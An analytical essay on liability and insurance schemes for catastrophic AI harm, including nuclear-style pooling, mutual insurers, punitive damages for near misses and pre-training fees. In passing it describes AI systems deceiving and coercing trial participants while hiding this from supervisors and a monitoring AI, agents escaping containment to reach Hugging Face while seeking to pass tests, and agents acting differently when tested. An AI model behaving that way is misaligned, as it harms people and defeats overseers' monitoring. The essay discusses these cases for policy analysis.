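An insurance mandate could also apply to developers. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues observe in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (2024) that the case for making individual road users buy insurance weakens once cars drive themselves, because liability moves to the manufacturers. If liability for AI agents likewise moved to developers, the register would need to list a handful of developers instead of perhaps 100,000 operators. They add that someone who misuses AI, such as a terrorist building a weapon, may have no assets a court can reach. A mandate could still ensure that a liable developer is insured, even though terrorists would ignore it.

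### How the nuclear industry pays for accidents

Since the 1950s, when power companies first considered building nuclear reactors, the United States has had to deal with companies that could not pay for the damage from their worst possible accident. The power companies could not get enough private insurance to reassure investors, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. In its present form, the Act combines private insurance with a levy on every reactor owner.

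Under the Act, victims don't have to work out whether the plant's owner, its builder or the maker of a faulty valve was to blame, because the owner's cover pays on behalf of whoever is liable. Many other countries get a similar result through exclusive liability, which makes the plant's operator the only party that victims can sue. The operator can usually still try to recover the money from others, for example under a contract. Insurers like exclusive liability because they can put all their capacity behind one policy instead of spreading it over many suppliers.

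Private insurers cover the first $500 million or so. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors pay a levy. Trout and colleagues put the total levy at about $13 billion. That figure appears to predate a 2023 inflation adjustment, which raised the maximum to about $158 million per reactor for each accident, before a possible 5 per cent surcharge. With about 94 reactors, the levy would now raise roughly $15 billion. Owners pay at most about $25 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take over six years.

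These two layers total about $15.5 billion, which is the cap on the industry's liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes this cap as the maximum insurance available to the industry. Trout and colleagues count the government as the layer above it.

The levy has never had to pay anyone. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million, well within their own layer. The Act's record is therefore good evidence that a layered scheme can get an industry started, but little evidence of how well it would pay out after a disaster. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, several times what the American layers could supply. European cover is smaller still. The Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, requires at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300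 million from a group of states, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*.

Victims of a nuclear accident hardly need tracing at all. A reactor has a licence and a known owner, and it can't move.

### Copying the nuclear model for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for developers of the most advanced AI models. The rules would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or could easily have caused them. Lawmakers might define these events by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, or whether they involved, for example, a biological weapon or critical infrastructure.

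The developer alone would be liable for such events, up to a cap, whether or not it had been careful, and it would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent these accidents most cheaply, and that operators can do less to prevent them as models become more autonomous.

Trout argues that a liability cap need not make companies careless, because their assets already limit what they pay. A cap well above those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would make them responsible in practice for more damage than they are now. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make them any more careful, though it might make them scale back their activity.

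He also expects insurance to correct a bias in which companies get ahead. If nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, the companies that rush forward will tend to be those that most underestimate the danger. Insurance would make them factor in a premium due this year, even if they don't believe a catastrophe will happen.

Under Trout's rules, the hospitals would have to show which developer's model caused the damage, but they would not have to find the software firm. This would help them if the model ran on its developer's servers, or if experts could recognise it from its behaviour. But the firm would owe the hospitals nothing, even if it had left its passwords unsecured. The developer might recover the firm's $2 million under their contract. It could also refuse to serve the firm until the firm secured its passwords, but only if the developer knew who its customers were.

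The nuclear levy works partly because it is collected on so many reactors, but Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80 per cent of AI deployments. If five developers each paid what the owner of one reactor pays, they would raise $790 million. To match the nuclear levy's total, they would have to pay $3 billion each, which the biggest could manage, and to raise $100 billion, $20 billion each.

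A levy collected after a disaster also depends on the industry still being able to pay. Nuclear operators would still have income after an accident because people go on buying electricity. But Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could destroy investors' confidence and set off a wider market crash. Developers would then owe the levy just when they would struggle most to raise the money. Collecting it in advance would avoid that problem, but would tie up a great deal of money for a disaster that may never happen.

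### A mutual insurer

Developers could also insure one another. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist propose a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies. It would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool safety research. Dattani, Trout and Kvist argue that ordinary lawsuits won't do this, because courts are slow and most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

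Shipowners have pooled their liability through mutual clubs since the 19th century. Afroze (2026) recounts in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* that a British law of 1854 exposed them to new claims, including for injured crew and passengers, which existing insurers did not want to cover. The owners set up their first club the following year. Twelve clubs now cover more than 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share any claim above $10 million and together buy reinsurance for claims of up to $3.1 billion. If that runs out, the clubs can call on their members for more, up to about $9 billion.

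So a mutual this size could pay for damage several times California's threshold, but would cover less than a tenth of a $100 billion loss.

In 1990 the House of Lords ruled that the clubs of two insolvent shipowners owed nothing to the people with claims against those owners. The clubs' rules promised to reimburse a member only for claims the member had already paid, and the shipowners had no money to pay any. Treaties on oil spills and some other kinds of damage now let victims claim directly from the insurer. An AI mutual would need a similar rule, or victims might get nothing when the company responsible is insolvent, which is when they would most need the mutual to pay.

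Anyone claiming against a shipowners' insurance club has to know which ship did the damage. An AI mutual would similarly pay only when a member was liable, and a hobbyist would not be a member. Afroze wants wider membership, with separate pools for finance, healthcare and employment that include deployers as well as developers. Membership would be compulsory above certain thresholds, such as using AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Victims could claim from a pool without proving fault, and the pool would then recover money from any member that had broken the rules.

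Such thresholds measure how much a company uses AI, which is a poor guide to how dangerous its agents are. The software firm might never reach a threshold. Because it sells scheduling software, it also has no obvious reason to join a healthcare pool, even though its agent can reach hundreds of hospitals.

A mutual of AI developers would have far fewer members than the shipowners' clubs. Suppose five developers join and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a $20 billion loss. In about 95 years out of 100, there would be no claim. In the others, each member would usually have to pay $4 billion. The mutual would reduce the bill for the developer that caused the accident, but it would not make bills easier to predict.

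Equal sharing also weakens the incentive to be careful. A developer that halved its own risk would save the group $100 million a year but keep only $20 million. The mutual would have to make up for this by charging riskier members more or inspecting them.

### Making rivals pay the rest

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes that if a frontier AI company causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier companies should have to pay the rest. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on the American guaranty associations, through which solvent insurers pay a failed insurer's customers.

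Suppose an accident does $100 billion of harm, the developer responsible can pay $20 billion, and it has four equally risky rivals. Under shared liability, each rival would owe $20 billion. The victims would receive the full $100 billion if every rival could pay.

The scheme does not directly give the first developer any more reason to be careful, because the developer still loses only its own $20 billion. A precaution that cuts its yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent is worth $500 million a year to society but only $100 million to the developer. Under the scheme, its four rivals gain the other $400 million, or $100 million each. If the precaution costs $300 million, the developer won't buy it alone, but all five companies would gain by sharing the cost.

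Friedman hopes this will lead companies to watch one another and share safety research. He also thinks it would ease the race between them, since a company that pushes a rival into cutting corners may have to pay for the resulting damage. He points out that many large American law firms insure each other through mutuals, even though they compete fiercely.

It is less clear that AI companies would let their rivals inspect them closely enough. A developer that opens its laboratory to four competitors may give away the research its lead depends on. Each rival would also prefer the other three to pay for the inspections. Competitors that meet to agree how fast to develop their products could break antitrust law, so Congress might have to exempt them.

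Friedman would set each company's share by its riskiness, using a formula that might include its computing power and its revenue from AI. Those figures are easy to calculate, but they mostly measure size, so a developer that doubled its spending on safety would owe just as much for its rivals' accidents as before. To reward that spending, the formula would have to include something like safety test results.

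A large enough bill could bankrupt the careful companies along with the careless one. Guaranty associations usually limit what they can demand from each insurer in a year, and a scheme for AI would probably need a similar limit, which would leave some victims unpaid.

Victims would still have to show that a member of the scheme was liable. But since all the members pay anyway, a legislature could let victims claim if they can prove that a member's model caused the damage, even if they can't prove which member's. That would be fairer than dividing liability by market share among unconnected companies, because the members would have had the duty and the opportunity to supervise each other.

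### What victims would collect from a $100 billion loss

Suppose a developer is liable for $100 billion and can pay $20 billion itself. The table assumes a $1 billion policy for compulsory insurance, the current nuclear cap, and the shipowners' $9 billion for the mutual.

| Scheme | What victims collect | What they must trace the harm to |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 billion | The developer |
| Compulsory insurance | $21 billion | The insured developer |
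| Nuclear model | $15.5 billion | The developer's model |
| Mutual insurer | $29 billion | A liable member |
| Shared residual liability | $100 billion, if four rivals can raise $20 billion each | A liable member |

Copying the nuclear scheme would leave victims worse off than having no scheme, because the liability cap would protect assets they could otherwise have claimed. Trout's proposal therefore depends on his advice to set the cap well above what a developer owns.

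If a court found only the software firm liable, neither a mutual of developers nor the developers' rivals would pay anything. The hospitals would have only the firm's $2 million and whatever insurance the law required it to buy. Trout's version would help the hospitals more because it makes the developer liable even when the operator was the careless one.

### Does insurance make companies more careful?

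The standard objection to using insurance as a safety measure is that insured companies have less to lose, which creates moral hazard. Trout accepts that moral hazard exists and asks when insurers do enough to outweigh it, a result he calls a "net regulatory effect".

Insurers can leave the customer to pay the first part of each loss, charge risky customers more, inspect them, or refuse to pay if they broke the terms of the policy. They can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws. Trout, Dattani and Kvist give two examples in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. American insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tested electrical products for fire hazards, and in 1959 they founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars for crash safety and campaigned for airbags. Trout, Dattani and Kvist say that the institute contributed to a 90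 per cent fall in road deaths per mile over the 20th century. It may have, but so did better roads, seat belts and federal safety rules, and the institute was founded more than halfway through the century.

Trout's article also describes insurers that failed. Some charged too little to win customers, or didn't cooperate with one another. Others encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

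As in Shavell's model, much depends on whether insurers can see how careful a customer is. Some evidence suggests they can't yet do this for AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risks adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, and an "adequate" system need not be "mature", but the gap is still worrying.

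Trout and colleagues want insurers to test agents and use the scores to set premiums. An insurer can run an agent through thousands of simulated tasks before it sells a policy, which it could not do with a ship's crew. Tests would make care much easier to observe, provided that agents behave the same way when nobody is testing them. They may not, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been looking for ways to pass a test.

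For now, many insurers exclude AI instead of setting standards that customers could meet, which Allen calls regulating "by withdrawal".

### A narrow mandate or a broad one

Trout doesn't want lawmakers to require insurance for every use of AI. He thinks insurers can contribute much less where the risks are small or fall on the insured company's own customers, because customers already punish companies whose products fail. A broad mandate would make companies buy modest policies for everyday mistakes and leave catastrophes uncovered.

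Trout would require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally with a single specialised insurer. In his 2024 paper, he explains that a monopoly could be an advantage because it avoids two problems with competition. An insurer that pays for safety research also helps its competitors, and one that makes strict demands may lose customers to a more lenient rival. A monopoly insurer could overcharge, but not if it were a mutual owned by its customers.

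Trout would also ban pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover itself. The risk then stays with the company, so no outsider has a reason to examine it.

The nuclear industry provides his best evidence. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by power companies, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded in December 1979. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* reports that public support for nuclear power had fallen from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent after Three Mile Island, so an accident at one plant hurt every company. INPO inspects its members' plants. When one power company ignored its warnings, INPO showed them to the company's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

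This is impressive, but it is limited evidence about insurance. NEIL mainly covers damage to its members' own plants, so its example tells us more about how owners protect their property than about how insurers protect other people. INPO also worked alongside a government regulator that could shut a reactor down. Frontier AI developers have no such regulator, and fear of the insurer alone might not be enough.

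Dattani and Trout both work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that could gain business from a mandate. A note in Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) says that he finished the research before joining the company. He had already proposed the nuclear model in 2024 as an independent researcher, so the job does not explain his views. The case for the mutual deserves more caution because he and Dattani published it while working there.

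### The case against, from cyber insurance

Law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff make the opposing case in a 2025 paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. They cite cybersecurity, where companies have faced lawsuits and bought insurance for years without becoming reliably secure.

One reason is that lawyers can limit what companies and insurers learn from a breach. In an earlier study based on more than 60 interviews, Schwarcz, Wolff and a colleague found that after a breach, insurers often send customers to a specialist lawyer, who directs the investigation. Lawyers may tell the investigators not to write a full report, to keep the findings out of court. The company then learns less about how to prevent another breach, and the insurer learns less about what to require of its other customers.

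Insurance could discourage companies from keeping the records needed to trace AI agents. The logs that show which agent did the damage may also show that the operator was careless, and an insurer that will have to pay for that carelessness has a financial reason to want as little as possible in writing. Trout and colleagues want insurers to require a detailed technical report before settling a major claim, and governments to change the rules on evidence so that companies don't gain by hiding what they know.

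Cyber insurers have improved with experience. After ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, many of them learned from thousands of claims to refuse customers who did not use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity as well as a password).

Trout could reply that cyber insurance resembles the broad mandate he rejects, with many insurers competing to sell policies to many small customers. But his narrow mandate would give insurers much less chance to learn. An insurer of catastrophes might go 20 years without a claim. During that time, a lax insurer would look as good as a strict one and have lower costs.

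### Insurers or auditors?

Several American bills would have private auditors check AI developers. According to Weil, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed auditors. Connecticut has passed a law setting up a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations.

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own auditors. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for the business of the banks whose securities they rated and gave many bad securities high ratings. An auditor that wants to be hired again has the same incentive to be lenient.

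He would make developers buy liability insurance and have the insurers audit them, because an insurer that approves a dangerous developer has to pay for the damage. He notes that UL earned its reputation while fire insurers backed it. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but the system still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn. Frontier AI can harm people who never bought it, so customers' demands for safety won't keep an auditor honest.

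I find this convincing for losses that insurers see fairly often, but the financial crisis also provides a counterexample. The insurance group AIG had promised to cover losses on huge amounts of the same kind of mortgage securities. Although its own money was at stake, it misjudged the risk so badly that the American government had to rescue it. Having to pay for a mistake doesn't help much if the mistake is rare and enormous, and the premiums look like profit until it happens.

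Weil concedes much of this. He expects premiums to reflect only the harms that private capital can pay for, which he calls the "insurable layer". An insurer could not pay in full for larger harms either. Weil therefore wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and to be liable for false ones, and he would keep public oversight of the most extreme risks.

Weil and Trout therefore disagree about where insurers are most useful. Trout wants them to concentrate on catastrophes, because developers' own incentives are weakest there. Weil trusts them most with ordinary losses, because insurers can pay for their mistakes at that scale. Both might support insuring a loss of a few billion dollars, which is too large for most companies to take seriously but small enough for a well-funded mutual to pay.

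Weil hopes that insurers will also reduce the larger risks, since the same precautions often prevent both small and large accidents. Stronger containment, for example, might have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face, and it could also stop a far more dangerous escape. This is plausible for measures that prevent accidents from starting, but it fails for safeguards that only make a catastrophe smaller, such as an emergency shut-off. An insurer, like an operator, has no financial reason to insist on such a safeguard if the remaining damage would still bankrupt it.

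## Can harms too large for anyone to pay be priced in advance?

Five rich developers might together be able to pay for $100 billion of damage, but not for a million deaths, which would come to about $10 trillion at the value American regulators put on a life. If a catastrophe closed the courts or killed everybody, nobody could order or collect payment. A company therefore has a financial reason to care about such a risk only if it has to pay before the catastrophe happens.

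Gabriel Weil calls harms too large for anyone to pay "practically non-compensable". In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, he said that insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion, although his own paper put the limit at $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and raise it for any company that proved it could buy more cover. He expects that making several companies liable for the same harm would change little, raising the largest payable sum by less than ten times.

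### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes using smaller accidents to charge companies for the risk of harms too large to pay for. When an AI system does harm that its developer can pay for, but could easily have done far worse, the court would award the usual compensation plus punitive damages equal to the expected cost of the uninsurable catastrophe the developer had risked.

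In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system monitoring it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, the participants would share $2 billion in punitive damages on top of their $10 million in compensation.

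In a less extreme example, again with invented figures, a large developer runs an agent that breaks into a dozen hospitals and does $50 million of damage. The court finds that running the agent with so few safeguards had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the developer owes $1 billion in punitive damages, 20 times the hospitals' loss. This award is for harm that nobody suffered, unlike the multiplier for untraced accidents, which makes up for harm to other victims.

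The proposal could give developers an incentive that ordinary damages can't. A developer that would go bankrupt either way saves nothing by installing a shut-off that halves the harm from a catastrophe. Under Weil's rule, the shut-off would cut the punitive award after the $50 million accident from $1 billion to $500 million.

But the developer must still be able to pay. If the court put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10, the award would be $100 billion. Weil accepts that even the award for a near miss would be uncollectable if the risk were large enough. The software firm could not pay for the $50 million accident, let alone the punitive damages. Weil's proposal works best for wealthy developers that take small risks of enormous harm.

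### Would American courts award it?

Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks victims could rarely prove against an AI developer. He argues that this requirement makes little sense if the aim is deterrence, and that state courts or legislatures could drop it. The requirement may be less of an obstacle than he fears. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan thinks that if a developer released a dangerous model and then pleaded that it had no way to reduce the danger, this defence would "invite a punitive damages award".

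The size of the award is a bigger problem. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court struck down $2 million in punitive damages for a car buyer who had lost $4,000. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It based its guideline that punitive damages should stay below ten times compensation on the constitutional guarantee of due process. It added that when compensation is already substantial, an equal sum in punitive damages may be the most that courts can allow.

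A court following this guidance would probably cut the $1 billion award to between $50 million and $450 million, so the developer would pay between 5% and 45% of the expected catastrophic harm. In Weil's clinical trial, nine times the participants' loss is $90 million, which is 4.5% of the $2 billion he wants the developer to pay.

There is some precedent for counting harm that didn't happen. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that it had meant potential harm to the plaintiff, and that juries may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. The award against the developer would look proportionate if courts could count the whole expected catastrophe, but nearly everyone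 a trillion-dollar catastrophe would hurt is outside the hospitals' lawsuit.

Trout (2024) objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that this use of punitive damages is unprecedented and may be unconstitutional. Weil replies that a statute would give companies fair warning, which is part of what due process requires. But fair warning doesn't settle what ratio of punitive to compensatory damages the Constitution allows. Lawmakers might do better with a civil penalty for creating the risk, much as drunk drivers are fined even if they hit nobody. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but courts judge whether a fine is excessive mainly by the seriousness of the offence, so one victim's loss would matter less.

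### Estimating one chance in a thousand

A jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would award $100 million, while one that put it at 1 in 100 would award $10 billion. Trout expects such estimates to be improvised and to vary widely. He also doubts that developers would learn from them which dangers to reduce, and suggests that they might consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety.

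The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a formula that would leave juries less discretion. Punitive damages would rise with the number of warning signs present from a fixed checklist, such as whether the system had been improving itself. Weil told AXRP that the formula seemed arbitrary and that many of the signs are matters of degree, so juries would still need to use judgment.

His main reply is that juries need only be right on average, because developers act on what they expect to pay. He adds that any policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed, while a regulator has to guess beforehand.

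The point about evidence is a good one, but it is not enough for awards to be right on average when the errors are large. Suppose 99 juries in 100 award nothing, and the other puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10 and awards $100 billion. The average award is the correct $1 billion, but a developer that can pay only $20 billion expects to pay just $200 million.

### When small accidents are rare or hidden

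Weil's damages deter a developer only if it expects a small accident to come before the catastrophe. If it thinks there's a 50 per cent chance of such an accident, a $1 billion award costs it $500 million on average, so the court would have to double the award to $2 billion. If victims could also trace the accident only one time in five, the court would have to award $10 billion, or 200 times the hospitals' loss.

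Weil concedes that his approach works poorly where small accidents are rare. They may be rarest for the most dangerous systems, since an AI system capable of enormous harm might also be capable of hiding its smaller misdeeds. Weil points out that the accidents don't have to happen for his approach to work, as long as developers expect to be sued if they do. But the threat of lawsuits will not deter a developer with good reason to expect no small accidents.

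Weil also concedes that his proposal could reward a developer for suppressing small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, the developer in the clinical trial could stop its system from contacting patients, which would prevent further lawsuits from them but leave the system just as likely to deceive its supervisors. To address this, Weil would make the damages depend heavily on how much preventing the small accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. This makes superficial fixes less rewarding, but nobody pays for a catastrophic risk that has no associated small accidents.

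A developer could also hide its accidents. If governments survived a trillion-dollar disaster, police forces and intelligence agencies everywhere would look for the cause. A $50 million accident would attract far fewer investigators, and the victims might mistake it for an ordinary hack. To claim Weil's damages, they would have to discover that an AI agent caused the accident and trace the agent to its operator. They would then have to show how much worse the accident could have been, and most of the evidence for that is in the developer's own logs and test results.

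Punitive damages also give the developer more reason to keep quiet. If the victims of the $50 million accident have a one in five chance of tracing it to the developer without its help, the developer saves an average of $40 million by staying silent when courts award only compensation, and $840 million when they add $1 billion in punitive damages. Companies often took months to disclose the incidents of 2026 even without such a penalty.

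Ramakrishnan argues that fear of damages also discourages developers from investigating risks, because their records could help victims prove recklessness. That fear could also encourage them to release a dangerous model for download, because victims would find it harder to prove which model the attacker used.

He suggests that legislatures could make developers pay extra damages if they failed to discover or disclose an incident, and could make directors personally liable for a catastrophe if the company had not hired independent investigators. Extra damages for nondisclosure would suit near misses, because a large developer could usually still afford them. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would give victims six years to sue after they discover an injury, which would help when injuries are discovered late.

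### Charging developers before they train a model

Trout proposes collecting the money before anything goes wrong. The government would promise to cover developers' liability for uninsurable disasters, a promise called an indemnity. Any developer that trained a model using more than a set amount of computation, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run.

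If a run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to $1 trillion of harm, the fair fee would be $1 billion. This equals the punitive award in the earlier example, but the developer would owe it even if no accident happened. After a disaster that left the government functioning, victims could claim from the state. Trout acknowledges that governments, too, are judgment-proof if everybody dies. The indemnity would then be worthless, but the fee would still work as a tax on the risk.

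Because the developer pays in advance, nobody needs to trace a catastrophe to its source in order to price it. The government needs a register of developers and a way to detect large training runs. Identifying developers should be much easier than finding the operators of agents, since training a frontier model takes a huge data centre.

Trout wants to spend part of the fees on safety research through a matching formula called quadratic financing. A project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula therefore favours research that several developers consider useful, which might otherwise go unfunded while each waited for the others to pay.

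### How the Bayesian Truth Serum works

To set the fee, the government has to estimate the risk. Trout would have it regularly survey experts, including the developers. The government can't pay them for correct answers, because nobody can check whether the chance of a disaster was really 1 in 1,000. Trout would instead score their answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004.

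Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the other experts will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the experts predicted. Its score is

log(actual share of experts who gave it ÷ predicted share),

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everybody's predictions. Experts earn further points for predicting the others' answers accurately.

Suppose the survey asks whether the chance of a particular disaster is above 1 in 1,000. The experts predict that 20 per cent of them will say yes, but 30 per cent do. "Yes" then scores log(30/20), or about 0.41, and "no" scores log(70/80), or about −0.13.

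The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen alarming test results will expect more of her colleagues to be alarmed than the average expert does. She therefore expects the group's prediction for "yes" to be too low, which would make "yes" the better-paid answer. So she does best by answering honestly, provided she believes enough others will too.

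Developers have a reason to lie, because low estimates mean low fees. Trout suggests making the survey payments much larger, or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Under the second option, a developer that understated the risk would lower its competitors' fees but not its own. He would also survey mostly independent experts, fine anyone who colluded, and stop participants from polling the experts just beforehand.

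The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards honesty rather than accuracy. If most experts share a mistaken belief, they will honestly recommend the wrong fee. Trout says the available studies support the theory but that it needs more tests. In experiments he cites by Weaver and Prelec (2013), people paid by this method were less likely to claim to recognise things that didn't exist, but estimating the chance of an AI disaster is a much harder task.

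### Problems with the fee

Expert opinion on AI risk varies as widely as juries' estimates might. The fee in the example would be $100 million if the survey's estimate of the chance were 1 in 10,000, and $10 billion if it were 1 in 100. Developers would have a lot to gain by challenging the survey's questions, the choice of experts and the method of combining their answers.

The fee might also fail to reward care. Trout criticises the fees for American nuclear indemnities, which multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number and so rewarded owners only for building smaller plants. But in his own sample survey question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for an AI system trained with a given amount of computation. If they estimated only that, a careful developer would pay the same as a careless one that used the same amount of computation. The experts would need to assess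 each developer separately and know a lot about its safeguards.

Politicians might also set the fee too low. In 2012 Congress ordered the federal flood insurance programme to move its premiums closer to the true risk, then reversed much of the change in 2014 after homeowners protested. In 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt. AI developers could lobby for similar treatment, and an underpriced indemnity would subsidise the risks the fee was supposed to discourage.

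The scheme would not cover some developers. A Chinese company would not have to pay an American fee for a model that anyone in America can download, and someone who removed that model's safeguards would use too little computation to reach the threshold. The scheme also doesn't charge operators. The software firm might pay slightly more to rent its agent, but locking away its passwords would not lower the price.

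Weil likes taxes on carbon dioxide because every tonne does the same damage, but he told AXRP that AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. He doubts that anyone can accurately assess a model's danger before it has done some harm. Trout's fee depends on such an assessment, but it can cover catastrophes that come without warning, which Weil's damages cannot.

### The case for direct regulation

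van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulation should do most of this work, with liability filling the gaps. A government could set safety standards, monitor whether developers meet them, and require a licence to develop or release the most dangerous systems. It could order a developer to install an emergency shut-off even if the developer would never have to pay for the catastrophe. An inspector could check the shut-off before release, without having to trace any harm.

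Van der Merwe and colleagues also stress that liability law adapts slowly because most claims settle before a court can clarify the rules. This is a particular problem for Weil's proposal, because a developer facing a billion-dollar claim over a near miss might settle generously with the victims. The victims would be better off, but other developers might never learn how much the risk had cost.

Weil replied that no regulator can write rules that make advanced AI safe, because nobody yet knows how to make it safe. A developer that pays for the remaining risk has a reason to keep looking for new precautions, while one that only has to follow rules can stop once it has complied. He also argued that regulators need the same estimates of risk as juries but have to make them earlier. He would combine licences with liability by having regulators set how much insurance each developer must carry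 before it can deploy a system.

He accepts that liability leaves gaps. It can't easily deal with election interference, and AI companies may need government help to keep foreign states from stealing their models. Liability also misses some indirect effects of releasing a model openly. If Meta's model helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI rushed out a dangerous system in response, that system's victims could not plausibly sue Meta.

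Ramakrishnan has since moved further towards regulation. In September 2024 he wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that detailed rules might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging, and that oversight by government bodies or independent experts was "urgently required" to make sure developers investigate and reduce the risks. He doubts that any change to liability law could fully remove developers' incentive to avoid finding or revealing dangers.

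He adds that liability can make a developer more reckless after its first disaster. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion causes $200 billion of harm and expects to lose everything when the case ends in three years. The developer may find a gamble with a small chance of earning $200 billion attractive, even if it risks a second disaster, because it has nothing more to lose. A regulator could suspend the developer's work until the case ends.

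Weil still puts liability first. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in February in which he would argue for making it "the central pillar of AI governance", with strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. But in his later article on auditors, he also keeps public oversight for the most extreme risks, so he and Ramakrishnan disagree less about those risks than about the role of liability in the rest of AI policy.

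Weil's objection to regulation is strongest against detailed technical rules, which could be wrong or quickly go out of date. A regulator that doesn't know how to make AI safe can still require developers to keep logs, report near misses and let outsiders test their models. It could also refuse a licence when a developer can't show that a model is safe enough. It would have to refuse before the developer released the model for download, because neither a licence nor a fee would give it control over the copies.
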